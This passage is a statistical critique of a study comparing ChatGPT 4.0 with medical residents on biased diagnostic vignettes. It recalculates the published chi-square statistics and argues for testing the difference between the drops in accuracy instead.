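| Distracting details | None | 72 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| | At the beginning | 72 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| | At the end | 72 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Disruptive patients, family medicine | Neutral | 63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| | Disruptive | 63 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Disruptive patients, internal medicine | Neutral | 74 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | Disruptive | 74 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Similar earlier cases | Not seen | 18 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
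| | Seen | 18 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia article | Not read | 19 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | Read | 19 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The published statistics, in the order of the table, are 5.47 (with 2 df), 0.28, 3.55, 7.29 and 1.21 (each with 1 df). Only 7.29, for similar earlier cases, is significant.

### How the published statistics were calculated

One formula reproduces all five statistics to two decimal places:

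X² = m × Σ (q − p)² / p

Here m is the number of residents, p is their accuracy, q is ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy, and the sum runs over the conditions. For similar earlier cases, this gives

18 × [(0.75 − 0.55)²/0.55 + (0.75 − 0.39)²/0.39] = 18 × (0.0727 + 0.3323) = 7.29

The formula counts only correct diagnoses, although wrong diagnoses are outcomes too. Including them changes each term from (q − p)²/p to (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)], which roughly doubles the term when accuracy is near 50%.

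When the formula leaves out the wrong answers, the observed and expected totals also differ. In the experiment with distracting details, 98.6 correct diagnoses were expected and 84.2 were observed. The rule of subtracting one degree of freedom applies when the two totals must be equal, but ChatGPT's number of correct diagnoses need not equal the residents'. In a test that includes the wrong answers, each condition contributes one degree of freedom, as separate yes/no items do, so three conditions give 3 df and two give 2.

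These two errors partly offset each other, because leaving out the wrong answers lowers the statistic and losing a degree of freedom lowers the threshold for significance.

The multiplier is also wrong, because it is the number of residents instead of the number of ChatGPT's responses. An accuracy of 0.75 with 18 residents becomes 13.5 correct diagnoses, which is not a possible count. The 50 repetitions don't enter the calculation, so the same accuracies would have given the same X² after 5 repetitions or 5,000.

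### Recalculation with both outcomes

The next table includes the wrong answers and uses one degree of freedom per condition. The first recalculated column keeps the number of residents as the multiplier, and the second uses the number of runs, 50, instead. The last column divides the values in the second recalculated column by 1 + n/m to allow for sampling error in the residents' figures.

| Experiment | Published | Residents as n | 50 runs | 50 runs, with error in the baseline |
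|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting details (3 df) | 5.47 (p = 0.065) | 9.32 (p = 0.025) | 6.47 (p = 0.091) | 3.82 (p = 0.28) |
| Disruptive patients, family medicine (2 df) | 0.28 (p = 0.60) | 0.65 (p = 0.72) | 0.52 (p = 0.77) | 0.29 (p = 0.87) |
| Disruptive patients, internal medicine (2 df) | 3.55 (p = 0.060) | 6.74 (p = 0.034) | 4.56 (p = 0.10) | 2.72 (p = 0.26) |
| Similar earlier cases (2 df) | 7.29 (p = 0.007) | 12.7 (p = 0.002) | 35.3 (p < 0.001) | 9.35 (p = 0.009) |
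| Wikipedia article (2 df) | 1.21 (p = 0.27) | 3.90 (p = 0.14) | 10.3 (p = 0.006) | 2.82 (p = 0.24) |

Including the wrong answers makes two more results significant, those for distracting details and for disruptive patients in internal medicine. With 50 runs as the multiplier, those two are no longer significant, but the Wikipedia result is. When the test allows for sampling error in the residents' figures, only the result for similar earlier cases remains significant, as in the published version. A full homogeneity test leads to the same five conclusions.

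The recalculated results agree with the published verdicts only by coincidence. The original calculation left out the wrong answers, which made its statistics too small, and treated the residents' accuracy as exact, which made a significant result too likely.

Even the last column is only illustrative, because we can't tell from the published averages how much independent information the residents provided. Each resident diagnosed several vignettes in each condition. In the Wikipedia experiment, all 38 residents took part in both conditions, although Schmidt and colleagues list 19 for each. With 38 residents, the last column's X² rises from 2.82 to 4.43 (p = 0.11). If each resident's two diagnoses per condition were independent, the baseline would have 76 observations and X² would be 6.19 (p = 0.045), which is significant at the 5% level.

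The family-medicine experiment also used different scoring for residents, who could earn half a point for a partly correct diagnosis, while ChatGPT's answers scored either 1 or 0. The residents' 0.64 is an average score, which may be higher than the share of their diagnoses that were fully correct.

### Did ChatGPT's answers vary?

The calculations with 50 runs assume that ChatGPT's answers varied from run to run like independent draws. The published accuracies suggest that the answers hardly varied, because nearly every accuracy corresponds to a whole number of vignettes answered correctly. After rounding, 0.58 and 0.25 are 7/12 and 3/12 with 12 vignettes, 0.67 and 0.50 are 4/6 and 3/6 with six, and 0.63 and 0.50 are 5/8 and 4/8 with eight. The accuracies in the last two experiments, 0.75 and 0.50, also correspond to whole numbers of vignettes. The only exception for ChatGPT 4.0 is 0.34,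 just above 4/12. All nine accuracies for ChatGPT 3.5 fit the pattern.

The averages would seldom have landed on such simple fractions if ChatGPT had got some vignettes right in 30 of the 50 runs and others in 45. Most likely, it gave the same diagnosis, or at least an equally correct one, nearly every time. This is an inference from rounded figures, and the fractions would look the same if the table showed a single run or the most common answer to each vignette.

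If the answers were nearly constant, the relevant sample size for generalizing to other patients is the number of vignettes, which ranged from four to 12 per experiment. One vignette changes accuracy by 8 percentage points when there are 12, 17 when there are six and 25 when there are four. In the two experiments on disruptive patients, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.50 and from 0.63 to 0.50, a difference of one vignette in each.

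Schmidt and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT treats a patient's disruptive behaviour as a further sign of disease. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because only one diagnosis out of six and one out of eight changed. The prompt also contained several vignettes, so a neighbouring vignette could have influenced a diagnosis.

### Accuracy in each condition and the drop between conditions

A larger problem is that the test answers a different question from the one the study asked. The study's null hypothesis was that ChatGPT is as sensitive to bias as the residents. Sensitivity to bias is the drop in accuracy from the neutral condition to the misleading one. If 1 stands for the neutral condition and 2 for the misleading one, equal sensitivity means

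q₁ − q₂ = p₁ − p₂

The goodness-of-fit test has a stricter null hypothesis, that ChatGPT's accuracy equals the residents' in both conditions:

q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = p₂

The second hypothesis implies the first, but not vice versa. If ChatGPT had scored 0.75 and 0.59 in the experiment on similar earlier cases, its 16-point drop would have equaled the residents' drop from 0.55 to 0.39. With 50 runs, the goodness-of-fit test would still have given X² = 16.5 and p = 0.0003, because ChatGPT would have been 20 points more accurate in both conditions.

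The Wikipedia experiment illustrates the opposite error. ChatGPT scored 0.50 whether or not it had been given the misleading article, while the residents' score fell 14 points, from 0.70 to 0.56. Schmidt and colleagues noted that the test did not reject the null hypothesis even though ChatGPT was clearly unaffected, probably because the residents' two conditions differed so little. But the 14-point difference was almost as large as the 16-point difference in the experiment that did give a significant result.

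The two experiments gave different results because of how accurate ChatGPT was overall. In the experiment that used similar earlier cases as the source of bias, it was 20 points more accurate than the residents in one condition and 36 points more accurate in the other. In the Wikipedia experiment, it was 20 points less accurate than they were without the misleading article and 6 points less accurate with it. About 90% of the published value of 1.21 comes from the condition without the article, where there was no bias to be sensitive to.

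A sum of squared gaps can't distinguish these patterns. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, used the same kind of sum to check whether participants in studies of unconscious perception were only guessing. They compared each participant's correct answers with the known chance level, much as the test here compares each condition with the residents' accuracy. Because scores above and below chance raise the sum equally, they combined it with a test of the group's average. A study of bias also needs a second test that uses the drop in accuracy.

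### Testing the difference between the drops

The quantity to test is the difference between the two drops:

D = (q₁ − q₂) − (p₁ − p₂)

Statisticians call this an interaction, because it measures whether the effect of one factor (the misleading information) depends on another (who makes the diagnosis). Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the general method for two independent estimates, which divides the difference by its standard error:

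z = D / √(SE²ChatGPT + SE²residents)

They warn that a significant drop in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the drops differ. The same problem arises with separate tests against an even split.

For a first calculation, suppose that ChatGPT gave 50 independent responses in each condition, that each resident gave one, and that different residents took part in each condition. For distracting details at the beginning, the residents' accuracy fell by 15 points and ChatGPT's by 33. D is 0.18, its standard error is 0.124, and z is 1.45. The table uses 38 residents for the Wikipedia experiment:

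| Misleading information | Residents' drop (points) | ChatGPT's drop (points) | D, with 95% interval (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details at the beginning | 15 | 33 | 18 (−6 to 42) | 0.15 |
| Details at the end | 10 | 24 | 14 (−11 to 39) | 0.27 |
| Disruptive patients, family medicine | 10 | 17 | 7 (−19 to 33) | 0.59 |
| Disruptive patients, internal medicine | 10 | 13 | 3 (−22 to 28) | 0.81 |
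| Similar earlier cases | 16 | 0 | −16 (−52 to 20) | 0.39 |
| Wikipedia article | 14 | 0 | −14 (−43 to 15) | 0.35 |

None of the differences is significant, including the one for similar earlier cases, where the test of accuracy levels rejected the null hypothesis every time. But the intervals are too wide to establish equal sensitivity. In the family-medicine experiment, ChatGPT's drop could have been anywhere from 19 points smaller than the residents' to 33 points larger.

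These standard errors are crude, and those in the last two rows are probably much too large. The same residents took part in both conditions of the Wikipedia experiment, so differences in their general ability largely cancel out when the drop is calculated. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* reports p = 0.016 for the residents' drop of 14 points, which implies a standard error of about 0.056, compared with the 0.11 assumed in the crude calculation.

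If ChatGPT's answers were constant, its drop on these vignettes was zero with almost no random error. Testing whether the two drops differ then amounts to testing whether the residents' drop differs from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.016 instead of 0.35. Likewise, the p-value for similar earlier cases is the residents' 0.03. So for these vignettes, there is reasonable evidence that prior information affected the residents more than ChatGPT. The published test detected this difference in only one of the two experiments, and for the wrong reason.

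Generalizing to other vignettes requires the results for each vignette tested. The researcher would subtract the residents' drop from ChatGPT's drop on every vignette and use the spread of these differences to judge their average, for example with a sign-flip test. The smallest two-sided p-value that test can give is 2/2⁸, or 0.008, with eight vignettes, 0.031 with six, and 0.125 with four. The prompt for the Wikipedia experiment gave ChatGPT only four cases to diagnose, so that experiment could not produce a significant result on this test. The data for a better analysis exist for at least one study, since Mamede and colleagues offer their case-level results on request.

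The researcher also has to decide whether to measure a drop as a difference or a ratio. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) shows that an interaction can be present when effects are measured as differences and absent when they are measured as ratios. The internal-medicine experiment on disruptive patients is nearly an example. ChatGPT's score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 and the residents' from 0.51 to 0.41, so ChatGPT's drop was about 3 points larger, but both kept about 80% of their correct diagnoses. Kowall and colleagues consider differences more relevant to clinical practice because they translate directly into numbers of patients, and they note that reporting guidelines recommend giving both measures. Differences suit this study too, but the researcher has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

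### Which of the study's findings hold up

ChatGPT 4.0 was less accurate whenever the vignette contained misleading information. If its answers were constant, this is a fact about these vignettes and needs no test, but it is harder to generalize to new ones. With distracting details at the beginning, ChatGPT 4.0's correct diagnoses fell from seven to three, and it lost one more in each experiment on disruptive patients, for a net loss of six over 26 vignettes. If no vignette changed from wrong to right, a sign test gives p = 0.031. If one did and seven changed from right to wrong, p = 0.070. ChatGPT 3.5 also lost accuracy with distracting details but scored 0.67 with both neutral and disruptive patients in the family-medicine experiment.

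The study reports average drops of 12 points for residents and 21 for ChatGPT 4.0 across these three experiments. Weighting the table's results by the number of residents gives these averages only if the condition with distracting details at the end is left out. Including it changes each average by only one point, to 11 and 22. But none of the separate comparisons shows that ChatGPT's drop was really larger than the residents'.

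The finding that prior information didn't affect ChatGPT also holds for the prompts tested. Schmidt and colleagues tried to make it use the earlier cases, first by telling it to keep them in mind and then by asking whether the new cases were similar, but it still gave the unbiased diagnoses. The comparison with people is less certain because the procedures differed. ChatGPT received the Wikipedia link and the vignettes in one prompt, while the residents had a six-hour gap between two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the other experiment, ChatGPT's prompt contained two earlier cases, while the residents had evaluated six.

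The residents' figures for similar earlier cases also appear to come from only half of the residents in that experiment. The accuracies of 0.55 and 0.39 match the average scores of the 18 second-year residents, which were 2.19 and 1.55 out of 4. The 18 first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, with 0.36 on the ordinary cases and 0.51 on those meant to mislead them. Over all 36 residents, accuracy was 0.45 in both conditions. ChatGPT's accuracy also did not drop, so it differs in this respect from the second-year residents but not from the whole group.

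The claim that ChatGPT and the residents were equally accurate has the least support. The abstract calls their accuracy "equivalent", but the study reports no equivalence test, and ChatGPT's accuracy in the table ranges from 20 points below the residents' to 36 points above. The paper also describes ChatGPT as slightly but consistently better when no misleading information was present. It was 3 to 20 points better in four of the five experiments and 20 points worse in the fifth.
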